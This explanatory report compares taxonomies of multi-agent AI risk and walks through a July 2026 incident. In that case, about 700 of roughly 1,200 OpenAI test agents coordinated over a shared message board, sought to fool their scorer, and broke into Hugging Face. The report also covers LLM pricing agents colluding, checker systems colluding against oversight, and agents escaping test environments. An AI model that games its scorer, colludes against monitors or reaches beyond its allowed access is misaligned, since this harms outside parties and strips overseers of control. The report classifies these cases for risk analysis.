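The catalogues merge cascading and correlated failures more often in their headings than in their explanations. Hammond and colleagues describe error propagation and correlated failures separately but put both under "network effects", one of their ten headings, so anyone who copies only the headings will lose the distinction. Bengio and colleagues likewise discuss both under reliability challenges.

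In Gradient Institute's 2025 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish conformity bias, which arises while agents influence one another, from monoculture problems, which come from how someone set the system up. Their 2026 report groups both under "false consensus", which agents can reach through errors they already share or by giving in to one another over several rounds. The glossary entry includes both routes, so readers can still tell them apart.

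One reason catalogues merge cascading and correlated failures is that "correlated" has two meanings. Statisticians call failures correlated when they tend to occur together, whatever the reason, so every cascade produces correlated failures in this sense. Hammond and colleagues seem to use this broader meaning when they warn, in discussing AI safety, that failures may become correlated as agents become more interconnected. Under network effects, they use the word more narrowly, for agents that fail alike because they rely on similar models.

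An investigator can often tell the mechanisms apart by giving each agent the original material again, without any messages from the others. In the oil example, the investigator would show the supplier's list to each of the three purchasing agents separately. If Agents B and C read €48 correctly, the error must have reached them from Agent A. If they misread it too, they share a flaw. The investigator should repeat the test several times, because an agent may read the list correctly once and misread it the next time.

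### Isolation and diversity

The distinction matters most for preventing these failures. Cutting or controlling the links between agents (isolation) reduces the number of further failures that each failure causes, while using different models (diversity) makes agents less likely to share a flaw.

Two examples from Gradient Institute's 2025 report show what happens when a company chooses the wrong one. In the first, Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents built on the same base model. Criminals find a language pattern that the model always misjudges, so all five agents approve the transactions. Cutting the links between the agents would not help, because each would make the same mistake alone. A detector built on a different model might catch the fraud, but the measurements of shared errors suggest a company should test this.

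In the second case, the manufacturer's forecasting agent read 10,500 units as 105,000. Running the procurement, planning and logistics agents on three different models would probably have changed little, since each would still have relied on the forecast. Requiring a person to approve unusually large orders would have stopped the error at the first step.

But isolation and diversity overlap as remedies, because diversity can also stop some cascades. Suppose a malicious instruction works on only one model, and every compromised agent sends it to three others. If all the agents run on that model, each compromise causes three more. If only a quarter of them do, each causes 0.75 on average, and the attack dies out even though every link is still open. Diversity would not stop a believable wrong price from spreading this way, because any model might accept it.

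Both remedies have drawbacks. Isolating an agent blocks corrections as well as errors, so it cannot learn from another agent that its figure is wrong. Diversity can make agents harder to coordinate, as in the driving experiment where two models followed different rules and blocked an ambulance. For shared flaws, Hammond and colleagues also suggest monitoring agents for correlated behaviour and introducing model updates gradually, which would let a company discover a new flaw before every agent has it.

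An emergency stop depends less on the cause of a failure, because it limits the damage whether the programs are reacting to one another or to the same signal. Reid and colleagues describe circuit breakers, which automatically halt an agent or a whole market once activity passes a set limit. A temporary halt in trading was part of the response to the 2010 crash. For designing such a halt, one merged entry may be enough. Before trading resumes, though, someone has to decide whether to change the links between the programs or the models.

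## Under how many headings do collusion, conflict and collective loss of control appear?

Collusion and conflict can arise even when every agent does what its owner asked, whereas in a cascade or a correlated failure at least one agent gets something wrong. A group of agents might also escape human control even if testing each agent alone would find nothing wrong. The catalogues use each of the terms "collusion", "conflict" and "loss of control" in several senses, so readers can easily match entries that have little in common.

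### How two sellers learn to keep a price high

Suppose two suppliers sell cooking oil to the same 100 kitchens. Each kitchen buys one drum a week from the cheaper supplier. If the prices match, each supplier gets 50 kitchens. Each supplier pays €40 per drum and has a pricing agent that can charge €46 or €50. The agent's only instruction is to make as much profit as it can. The table gives one agent's weekly profit.

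| | Rival charges €50 | Rival charges €46 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent charges €50 | €500 | €0 |
| Agent charges €46 | €600 | €300 |

In any single week, €46 is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the agents met only once, both would charge €46 and earn €300.

But the two agents compete every week. An agent that cuts its price earns an extra €100 that week, but its rival, having lost every customer, cuts its own price the next week, and from then on each earns €300 instead of €500. Suppose an agent values each week's profit at a fraction δ of the same profit a week earlier. Staying at €50 is then worth a total of 500/(1 − δ), and starting a permanent price war is worth 600 + 300δ/(1 − δ). Staying at €50 is worth more whenever δ is above one third, so even a fairly impatient agent does better by not cutting its price.

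A learning agent can discover this without any theory, by trying both prices and finding that it earns less in the weeks after a cut. The agents never exchange a message, and neither owner asked for a high price. Economists call this tacit collusion, and reserve "explicit collusion" for cases where the parties communicate. Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction will hold for AI agents, which may communicate in ways very unlike ours.

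Agents may keep a price high because they have learned to punish each other's cuts, or because they stopped experimenting too early to find out that a lower price would be more profitable. Customers lose the same amount if the price stays at €50 for either reason, but more experimentation would solve the second problem and might not solve the first.

### From pricing programs to language models

Early experiments used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations published in 2020 and 2021, which showed that independent Q-learning programs could reach prices above the competitive level without communicating.

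There is also evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. We would expect tacit collusion to raise margins more in two-station markets, because two sellers can watch and punish each other more easily than ten can. But the margins are only indirect evidence of what the algorithms had learned.

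Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested language models in a simulated Cournot market, where two firms chose how much of several products to make and prices rose when they made less. Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it up, with each concentrating on a different product. The researchers used six pairings of models, three with the same model on both sides and three with different models, and ran each of three conditions 90 times.

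In one condition, the firms had no rules about collusion. In another, their instructions banned it. In the third, a separate program watched the public market results, opened a case when they looked coordinated, and applied penalties from a rulebook published in advance. It did not directly change the agents' decisions.

Severe collusion occurred in 45 of 90 runs (50%) without rules and in 5 of 90 (5.6%) with enforced rules. A written ban did not reliably reduce it.

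The difference between 45 runs and 5 is much too large to be luck. But the researchers designed the enforcement system they were testing. Both the system and their measure of collusion relied on market results, so two agents that found a less visible way to collude might go undetected.

The failure of the written ban is surprising, because wording can greatly change the prices these agents charge. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with two sets of instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. Agents whose instructions stressed long-run profit charged high prices, sometimes above the monopoly price. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a reminder that lower prices can increase sales. Agents without the reminder also had this information, so the reminder apparently changed what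 the agents focused on.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how easily collusion breaks down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents that gave heavy weight to future profit set prices about 22% above the competitive level. Three agents reached 36%, but took longer. The markup fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. Agents that gave little weight to future profit priced competitively, as expected from the oil example.

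*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports high prices even with five firms. When GPT-4 ran the firms, average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The leading firms cut their output, and every firm profited from the higher prices. These firms chose quantities, whereas the agents in the "fragility" experiment chose prices, which may explain why the results differ. A regulator should not assume that adding a fifth competitor will prevent high prices.

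Mixing different kinds of agent does not always prevent collusion. A language model paired with a Q-learning program stayed near the competitive price for 1,000 rounds because the program could not interpret the model's attempts to cooperate. But half of the pairings that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested combined two different language models, so buying from different developers does not rule out collusion.

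In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), buyers and sellers both made offers, and sellers colluded more when they could message one another. GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oversight by a regulator could reduce collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure kept coordinating their prices even while the regulator was watching. The researchers note that people usually supervise real pricing systems to some extent.

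These experiments are good evidence that language-model agents can keep prices high without being told to. All of them used simulated markets, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens in real ones.

### Colluding against a supervisor

A safety scheme in which one AI system checks another will fail if the two collude, so it depends on the systems having different objectives. Some researchers think designers can prevent collusion fairly easily by restricting how the systems communicate, or by giving them different training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few studies have tested how well oversight schemes withstand collusion. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a formal method for testing whether several agents are acting as if they were one agent with a single goal. Under certain conditions, the method can rule this out, which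 could reassure someone who relies on two AI systems to debate each other honestly. It provides no evidence of how common the problem is.

Collusion in markets and collusion against oversight are different failures with the same name. Pricing agents that collude make money for their owners at customers' expense. When a checker colludes with the system it checks, the organisation that runs both is usually among the victims. A competition authority could address market collusion by changing the market's rules, but that would not help a developer whose monitoring system has stopped reporting problems.

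Collusion to evade oversight also fits headings about misalignment. In the MIT repository, subdomain 7.6, on multi-agent risks, lists collusion, while subdomain 7.1, on AI pursuing its own goals, covers systems that behave well only while someone is monitoring them. Two systems that help each other hide bad work fit both, so whoever classifies the case has to choose one. Bengio and colleagues put collusion under reliability instead.

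Hammond and colleagues list oversight collusion twice, once under the collusion failure mode and again among the implications for AI safety, where they call it "Collusion in Adversarial Safety Schemes".

Market collusion is easier to find, but one case can still appear under several headings. The case index in Hammond and colleagues' report lists the German petrol stations under collusion and under two risk factors, selection pressures and emergent agency. Selection pressure is a cause of the collusion, since owners keep the algorithms that earn the most. A catalogue that listed only breaches of the law might omit the case, because existing competition law may not cover programs that collude without an agreement.

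### When loyal agents harm one another

In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a helpful AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later, and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one person but causes trouble when other people's assistants do the same.

The table uses invented figures for two users, each with their own assistant. The first percentage in each cell is the chance that our user gets a table they like, and the second is the other user's chance.

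| | Other assistant books one table | Other assistant books everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Our assistant books one table | 80%, 80% | 30%, 95% |
| Our assistant books everywhere | 95%, 30% | 50%, 50% |

Booking everywhere raises our user's chance from 80% to 95% if the other assistant doesn't do the same, and from 30% to 50% if it does. Two loyal assistants will therefore both book everywhere, which leaves each user with a 50% chance, when they would have had 80% if neither assistant had done so. The restaurants also turn people away from tables that will stand empty.

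Neither assistant has made a mistake or disobeyed its user, so aligning each more closely with its user would not help. A faster assistant would only block more tables. A deposit on every reservation could help by making extra bookings costly for everyone.

The two oil suppliers' profits have the same structure. Each supplier gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. In the oil market, though, the kitchens benefit when the agents fail to cooperate. The same incentives can lead to conflict or collusion, and which one counts as the failure depends on how it affects people outside the game.

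A remedy for conflict can therefore cause collusion. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which agents cooperated better in dilemmas of this kind when they were more patient, meaning that they gave more weight to future rewards. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, patience also allowed sellers to keep prices high. Training a general-purpose agent to be patient might reduce the number of wasted restaurant tables but raise the price of cooking oil.

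Similarity between agents could have the same double effect. An agent that faces a copy of itself might reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so decide to hold back, which would suit restaurants but not the kitchens.

The experimental evidence on conflict is older than the evidence on collusion and includes fewer useful numbers. Besides the test in which language models had to share resources, Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation of international relations in which AI agents ran eight countries. The researchers tried five language models, and all five escalated in some way although peaceful options were available. Arms races developed even from a neutral starting position.

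Those models are now well behind the most advanced ones, which might behave better or worse. The agents also lose nothing in a simulated war, and a model may escalate because conflicts escalate in the stories it was trained on. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that developers routinely test what individual models can do but pay much less attention to how groups of them behave. They worry that competition will push deployed assistants towards aggressive strategies. Their reasoning is sound, but there are still no reliable figures on how often this happens in practice.

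Most catalogues would include the restaurant case, though under different names. Hammond and colleagues call it "conflict", and Bengio and colleagues use the same word for one kind of reliability failure. It resembles "mixed motive dynamics" in Gradient Institute's 2025 report and "strategic and incentive failures" in its 2026 report. These entries describe the same failure in this case, except that the 2025 report covers only agents with a single owner.

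The case could also count as an "infrastructure and environment failure" in Gradient Institute's 2026 report, because the agents have damaged a resource they share. The agents' incentives caused the blocked tables, so an auditor needs only one record that notes both.

### Developer races and military uses

Subdomain 6.4 in the MIT repository, "Competitive dynamics", covers companies and states that race to develop and deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. It can look like another entry for conflict because the incentives resemble those of the restaurant assistants. Each developer gains by moving faster, but everyone would be safer if all of them slowed down.

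However, the competitors in a developer race are organisations run by people, and the race can do harm without any agents interacting. If a company rushes out a shopping assistant that leaks card numbers, the failure belongs under 6.4 even if the assistant never meets another agent. Conversely, an unhurried developer with no rivals could sell the assistants that book up every restaurant in town. The two problems also need different remedies, such as a safety agreement between developers for the race and a booking deposit for the restaurants.

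A race can still lead to conflict between agents. Slattery and colleagues note that countries in an arms race might let AI conduct cyberattacks or control swarms of drones without human direction. If two such systems provoked each other, the race would be a cause of their conflict, and both entries would be needed.

Hammond and colleagues observe that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* mainly discusses competitive pressure on companies and states under the heading "AI races", so the heading's closest match in the MIT repository is 6.4.

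Subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons. Slattery and colleagues treat autonomous weapons mostly as the result of deliberate decisions by the people who control them, but acknowledge that the weapons can also malfunction. These conflicts are usually between people, with AI as one of the means. In a simulated war between eight AI-run countries, however, the agents' reactions to one another drive the escalation. This case belongs under 7.6 because of its mechanism, although a coder who classified it by harm could reasonably choose 4.2.

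A military case can also be listed under conflict without being a multi-agent failure as defined here. Hammond and colleagues describe an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003 and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. The index lists this incident under conflict, together with the Soviet Union's automated system for nuclear retaliation, but the 2003 case was a failure of supervision that involved only one automated system and its human operators.

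### Goals that belong to the group

Hammond and colleagues use "emergent agency" for goals or capabilities that a group has but its individual members lack. They compare it to termite colonies, which build elaborate mounds although a single termite could not build one and probably doesn't aim to.

Combining programs can produce a capability that none of them has alone. For example, one program might choose actions using only the score it receives at each step, while another predicts how well things will turn out but takes no action. If the first program learns from the second one's predictions, the pair can plan far ahead. Engineers use this combination, called actor-critic learning, on purpose. The worry is that someone could connect several harmless tools and get a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for.

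Group goals are harder to identify. Hammond and colleagues imagine a social network with many moderation bots. Each has instructions to increase engagement or remove posts that users dislike, but together they steadily shift users' political views. Hammond and colleagues would say the group has a goal if describing it as having one helps predict what it does next.

A sceptic could reply that this is only a feedback loop. Engineers could test that by removing a few bots. If the remaining bots changed their behaviour so that users' views kept moving in the same direction, it would be useful to say that the group had a goal. If the shift in views weakened, "feedback loop" would be an adequate description.

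In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of harmful emergent agency among advanced AI agents and called discussion of the subject "necessarily quite speculative". They say emergent agency is the only topic in their report without its own case study, yet their index lists two cases under it: the German petrol stations and the pair of language models that produced vulnerable code together.

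The second case is especially problematic because it also appears in the same chapter as an example of mere accumulation, in which parts add up without producing anything new. The report may therefore be inconsistent about whether there is any evidence of emergent capabilities in language models.

More recent experiments have found group-level effects, though not harmful goals. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) builds on the finding that a group of language models trying to agree on shared words can develop a bias towards certain words even when its members have none individually. The researchers varied the number of agents and found that the bias did not simply grow or shrink with group size, so a test on ten agents may not predict how a thousand would behave.

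*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measured synergy, meaning information about a group that cannot be found in any single member. For example, several agents' guesses might vary widely but always add up to 100, a pattern nobody could see by watching one agent. The researchers warn against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, and say it needs more study across different tasks.

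A shared bias or a pattern in a group's guesses falls far short of a collective plan to resist human control. None of these studies covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part.

### Four kinds of lost control

Readers may confuse emergent agency with three other entries in the MIT repository.

Subdomain 7.1 covers AI that pursues goals in conflict with those of its designers or users. Usually, one system has acquired the wrong goal, and its developer can test for that goal and try to remove it by retraining. Testing the moderation bots one at a time would reveal nothing, because the problem comes from how each bot's decisions affect what the others see, and the remedy would be to change those connections. But the definition of 7.1 refers to "AI systems" in general, so a coder could file a group's goal there.

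Subdomain 7.2 covers dangerous capabilities, including those a system gains from its tools or surroundings. If an AI service can design a toxic chemical only because it combines three tools, the risk fits both 7.2 and 7.6. The harm is the same under either heading, but a developer who reads only 7.2 may test each tool alone and wrongly conclude that the service is safe. Hammond and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous capabilities must start to include other agents.

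Subdomain 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", covers a slower process. Slattery and colleagues describe organisations handing decisions to AI to cut costs or keep up with competitors. If enough organisations do this, people may feel increasingly helpless about decisions they cannot understand or challenge. Critch and Russell's story of automated companies that nobody can shut down is an extreme version of this process.

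Gradual loss of control does not require a group goal. Managers approve each step, and each may be sensible on its own. The case for worrying about it is mostly arguments and stories, because a process that takes decades is hard to test. It could also make emergent agency more dangerous, since fewer people would be able to notice a group of agents starting to behave in a new way.

Hammond and colleagues mention an eventual loss of control under "Correlated and Compounding Failures" rather than under emergent agency. Their list of safety implications has a separate entry for "Dangerous Collective Goals and Capabilities", which repeats the chapter on emergent agency under another name. The short definition of 7.6 omits both emergent agency and miscoordination.

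### A crosswalk for the three failures

Across the five catalogues, collusion appears under six headings, conflict under seven and collective loss of control under eleven. These counts exclude entries for extortion, developer races and the general use of weapons. The table divides collusion and collective loss of control into two rows each because the versions need different remedies. "In part" marks a heading that covers only some cases.

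| Failure | Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Slattery and colleagues, 2026 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Reid and colleagues, 2025 | Reid and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion in markets | Collusion | 7.6, multi-agent risks | Reliability challenges | None | Strategic and incentive failures |
| Collusion against oversight | Collusion; collusion in adversarial safety schemes | 7.6; 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals | Reliability challenges | None | Strategic and incentive failures, if the agents serve different parties |
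| Conflict between deployed agents | Conflict | 7.6; 4.2, cyberattacks and weapons, if the harm is military | Reliability challenges | Mixed motive dynamics | Strategic and incentive failures; infrastructure and environment failures |
| Goals or capabilities found only in a group | Emergent agency; dangerous collective goals and capabilities | 7.6; 7.1; 7.2, dangerous capabilities | Loss of control | None | Evaluation, in part |
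| Gradual handover of control to AI | Correlated and compounding failures | 5.2, loss of human agency and autonomy | Risks to human autonomy | None | Oversight, in part |

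## Where would one real incident be filed in each catalogue?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a useful test of the catalogues because two detailed accounts of it exist. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, published a technical report in August. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same month. Two METR staff members and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

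### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 in the test. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used a shared internal service to ask other agents for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some acted as coordinators and assigned work to others, most of it on ways to get a passing score by cheating.

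The attack grew out of this work. On 11 July, one agent got into Hugging Face's systems, and others learned of it through the message board. Hundreds stopped their other work to help, and about 700 took part in all. They copied four private code repositories, among other data. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running, including the main coordinators, and METR's investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week later.

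The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. METR's investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to generate correct answers, but after reading a paper about the test, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks without attacking anyone.

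The accounts partly agree. In his summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, lists the search for solutions among the less common reasons. METR's conclusions about motive also call for some caution, because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records. They could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

### Four headings in the MIT repository

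The MIT repository collects risks rather than incidents, but other projects use its headings to label incidents. Four subdomains fit this incident under the MIT AI Risk Initiative's definitions.

| Subdomain | Words in the definition that fit | What they match |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | "unauthorized access" | Agents entered systems that OpenAI and Hugging Face meant to keep closed to them |
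| 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals | "in conflict with human goals or values"; "reward hacking" | Agents sought a passing score by means that OpenAI did not want |
| 7.2, AI possessing dangerous capabilities | "cyber-offense" | The models were able to break into a company's live systems |
| 7.6, multi-agent risks | "conflict or collusion" | Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate worked together |

The incident does not belong under the heading on cyberattacks and weapons (4.2 in the paper, 4.3 on the website), although a coder who went by the heading's name would add it as a fifth. The heading is in a domain that the MIT AI Risk Initiative defines as "intentional misuse of AI systems by bad actors", and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

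Subdomains 2.2 and 7.2 fit, but they describe what made the attack possible rather than why it happened. The harder choice is between 7.1 and 7.6. OpenAI calls the agents' conduct "misaligned behavior" and "reward hacking", and 7.1 mentions reward hacking. METR's report opens with 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate, which points to 7.6. The repository's coders classify a risk as its source presents it, so a careful coder could file the attack under 7.1 after reading OpenAI's report and under 7.6 after reading METR's.

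A coder who had both reports and could assign only one label would probably pick 7.1. The agents' conduct conflicted with OpenAI's goals whether or not they had ever interacted, so the coder could apply that heading without judging how much their cooperation mattered. But someone who later searched the database for multi-agent failures would then miss one of the largest on record.

Coders could also disagree about the repository's causal factors. The entity is clearly AI. Intent depends on whose goal the coder has in mind, because the agents broke in on purpose but OpenAI did not intend them to. The attack happened during an internal test, which suggests the timing was "before deployment", but METR attributes about 5% of the agents involved to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in public use. One coder could choose "before deployment" for timing and another "other".

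### The remaining catalogues

The next table files the attack in the other four catalogues from the crosswalks.

| Catalogue | Headings that fit | Likeliest single choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Reliability challenges; loss of control, in part | Reliability challenges |
| Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Collusion; emergent agency; multi-agent security; network effects | Collusion |
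| Reid and colleagues, 2025 | Conformity bias, in part | Conformity bias |
| Reid and colleagues, 2026 | Propagation and contagion; authorisation; oversight, in part | Authorisation |

Under the International AI Safety Report's categories, the attack is a malfunction, specifically a reliability challenge, because the agents did not work as their developer intended. It meets only half of the report's definition of loss of control. The agents operated outside anyone's control for several days, but Hugging Face could revoke their access, so regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

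The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of a "Loss of Control Risk Schema". A graded scale can record a partial loss of control, whereas a coder assigning a single label from the International AI Safety Report can only accept or reject the loss-of-control heading.

Hammond and colleagues first ask whether people want the agents to cooperate. OpenAI wanted these agents kept apart, so their cooperation was collusion. Hammond and colleagues' related entry on collusion in safety schemes fits less well, because it covers systems that are supposed to check one another, and these agents were not.

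Two careful coders could disagree about whether the incident counts as emergent agency. METR has fairly good evidence that the group had abilities no single agent had. The evidence of a group goal is more surprising. Some agents gave up their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the others, and "recruiter" agents looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. An observer who knew only each agent's assigned task would not have predicted this, but one who treated the group as having a goal might have.

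The attack included two rough versions of the test suggested for the moderation bots, which was to remove some members and watch the rest. In the first, the agent that started the message board handed its work to a successor with a larger budget, and the cheating projects continued. In the second, the attack faded after the main coordinators stopped on 12 July. But many other agents stopped at the same moment, so this is weak evidence about whether the attack depended on the coordinators.

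The agents' mistake about the scorer fits another of Hammond and colleagues' headings, network effects, which includes errors that spread. The first organiser told its successor that the scorer would be strict, and agents warned newcomers not to look at the generated answers in case the scorer disqualified them. But most of the agents ran on the same model and could read the same paper, so many of them may have reached the wrong conclusion separately. In that case the error was correlated as well as cascading. Either way, the catalogue would list the mistake and the collusion it led to as separate entries.

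The incident is harder to file in the two Gradient Institute reports. The 2025 report leaves out hostile behaviour, so it covers only the agents' shared mistake, under conformity bias. The 2026 report's heading for collusion, "strategic and incentive failures", does not fit, because all the attackers acted for one party, OpenAI. A coder could instead use "propagation and contagion" for the spread of false beliefs and attack methods, and "authorisation" for agents that acted without permission. If only one is allowed, "authorisation" seems the better choice, because it describes what was wrong with the attack itself.

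### How the incident databases recorded it

The attack has one entry, *Incident 1604*, in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports. The entry names the companies and models, gives a timeline and links to 12 reports. Its main text has no heading from the MIT taxonomy, but the database keeps classifications in a separate view, which may include one.

If the AI Incident Database labels the attack with the MIT taxonomy, the label is unlikely to be 7.6, the heading for multi-agent risks. The database's version of the taxonomy has 23 subdomains and ends at 7.5, so it predates that heading. Anyone who labels the attack with that version has to choose 7.1 or another older heading, even if the evidence strongly points to cooperation between agents.

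The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to label the database's incidents, does have the newer heading. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the model must choose exactly one of 24 subdomains. It is unclear whether the tracker has labelled incident 1604 yet, or which subdomain the model chose if it has.

The model's choice would depend heavily on which reports it read. The 12 reports in the database do not include METR's investigation. One, from the *Guardian*, describes a single agent that hacked a company "by itself", and another, from Reuters, refers to "the rogue agent". A model using only the first week's coverage would have had little reason to pick 7.6. A later report in the same entry mentions a swarm of 700, so the right label could change as the entry grows.

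According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the tool stores a short justification for each label, so a reader can at least see why the model chose it. There is little evidence yet on whether the labels are right for cases like this one. In the June pilot, two people labelled ten incidents for comparison with the models, and only two of the ten came from the domain that contains 7.6. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that a future version could score every heading for relevance. For the Hugging Face attack, that would keep 7.6 even if 7.1 scored higher.

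The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds incidents in news coverage and describes them automatically. It has at least three entries for this attack. The first, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, describes a malfunction during testing. The second, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), followed a week later. It adds four more victims and is labelled "Robustness & digital security" and "Safety". The August entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), mentions coordination between agents in its title.

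These entries share a mechanism, the same agents and at least one victim. They describe one event, which journalists understood better each time they reported on it, but anyone who counts entries will count it three times.

### Would one agent have done the same?

If one agent acting alone would have done the same damage, the attack is outside the scope of Hammond and colleagues' report and does not belong under heading 7.6 (multi-agent risks) in the MIT repository.

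Some evidence supports that reading. OpenAI describes an agent that, on 8 May, tried on its own to get internet access it was not supposed to have, and failed. On 13 May, another agent searched Hugging Face with someone else's login. On 9 July, two agents got past the limits of their test environments independently of each other.

OpenAI was not the only company affected. In AI Incident Database incident 1629, an Anthropic research model reportedly broke into a real company's application during a test, then stopped once it identified the target as real. The summary doesn't mention cooperation with other agents. If the summary is accurate, a breach of this general kind can happen without any multi-agent failure.

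The number of agents can also matter when they don't interact. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way into Hugging Face. If 1,200 agents try independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. The large number of agents would make a break-in likely, but it would not be a multi-agent failure as defined here, because no agent would have affected another.

The attack depended at several points, though, on agents using one another's discoveries, which separate agents could not have done. The agent that first got into Hugging Face had taken up a search that the founder of the message board had started. Once it succeeded, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR found that they joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", even though they recognised that the attack was outside their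 assigned task. OpenAI likewise names messages from other agents as one of three causes, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence.

The agents that gave up their own tasks are further evidence. An agent working alone gains nothing from an experiment that ends its run, because it can't use the result afterwards. METR's investigators say lone agents could not have done some of these experiments. They also think a single agent, even a very long-lived one, probably could not have matched several of the group's other achievements, but acknowledge that confirming this would take more experiments. Some of the coordination may have been a distraction, since by 13 July the group had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

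In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson calls the attack "importantly multi-agent". He works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also published Hammond and colleagues' report, so his agreement with their approach is not independent support for it.

On balance, the reports support 7.6 for the attack that took place, but not for every break-in these models might have carried out. A lone agent could well have tried to enter Hugging Face, and might have managed it, but it is much less likely that it would have kept up an attack on this scale for days. 7.1 also fits, because the agents were willing to cheat before they met. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it tested them with the instructions and software it uses in its products, a remedy that works on each agent separately.

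A test would run the same models on the same tasks with the same budgets, once with a shared channel and once without, in a simulated network where attacks couldn't harm anyone. If agents without the channel attacked outside systems about as often and got about as far, the number of agents would matter little. If they rarely did, the case for filing the incident under 7.6 would no longer depend on a reconstruction of one week in July.

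## How much do the catalogues overlap, and can it be measured?

The attack on Hugging Face fits four headings in the MIT repository, and two careful coders could reasonably choose different ones. Overlap between whole catalogues can be measured for the documents in the repository, because Slattery and colleagues publish a table of which of the 24 subdomains each document covers. Anyone can use the table to calculate an overlap score for two documents. The scores are easy to misread because they depend heavily on how many subdomains each document covers and on the rule that each risk gets only one label.

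### From entries to a score

A careful measurement takes five steps:

1. Choose the unit, which can be a heading or an individual risk.
2. Decide what counts as a match. For individual risks, this means the same mechanism, actors and harm.
3. Have two people code the same material without seeing each other's answers.
4. Calculate how well they agree, using a measure called Cohen's kappa.
5. Calculate how much the catalogues overlap, using the Jaccard index.

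Headings are much quicker to compare than individual risks. The report by Hammond and colleagues lists 33 specific instances of multi-agent failure or its causes, and the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues lists 50 sources of systemic risk. Comparing every instance with every source would mean judging 1,650 pairs.

An overlap score is only as reliable as the coding behind it, so measuring coder agreement comes first. If two people cannot agree on which entries belong under "Multi-agent risks", they will also disagree about which catalogues share that heading.

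### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, compares how often two coders agree with how often they would agree by chance. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

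Suppose two coders read the same 100 entries and decide whether each one describes a multi-agent risk. The figures are invented.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 2 | 3 |
| First coder: no | 3 | 92 |

The coders agreed on 94 of 100 entries, but most of those entries obviously have nothing to do with multiple agents. Each coder said "yes" to only 5% of the entries, and two people who said "yes" at random at that rate would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Of the eight entries that at least one coder called multi-agent, the coders agreed on only two.

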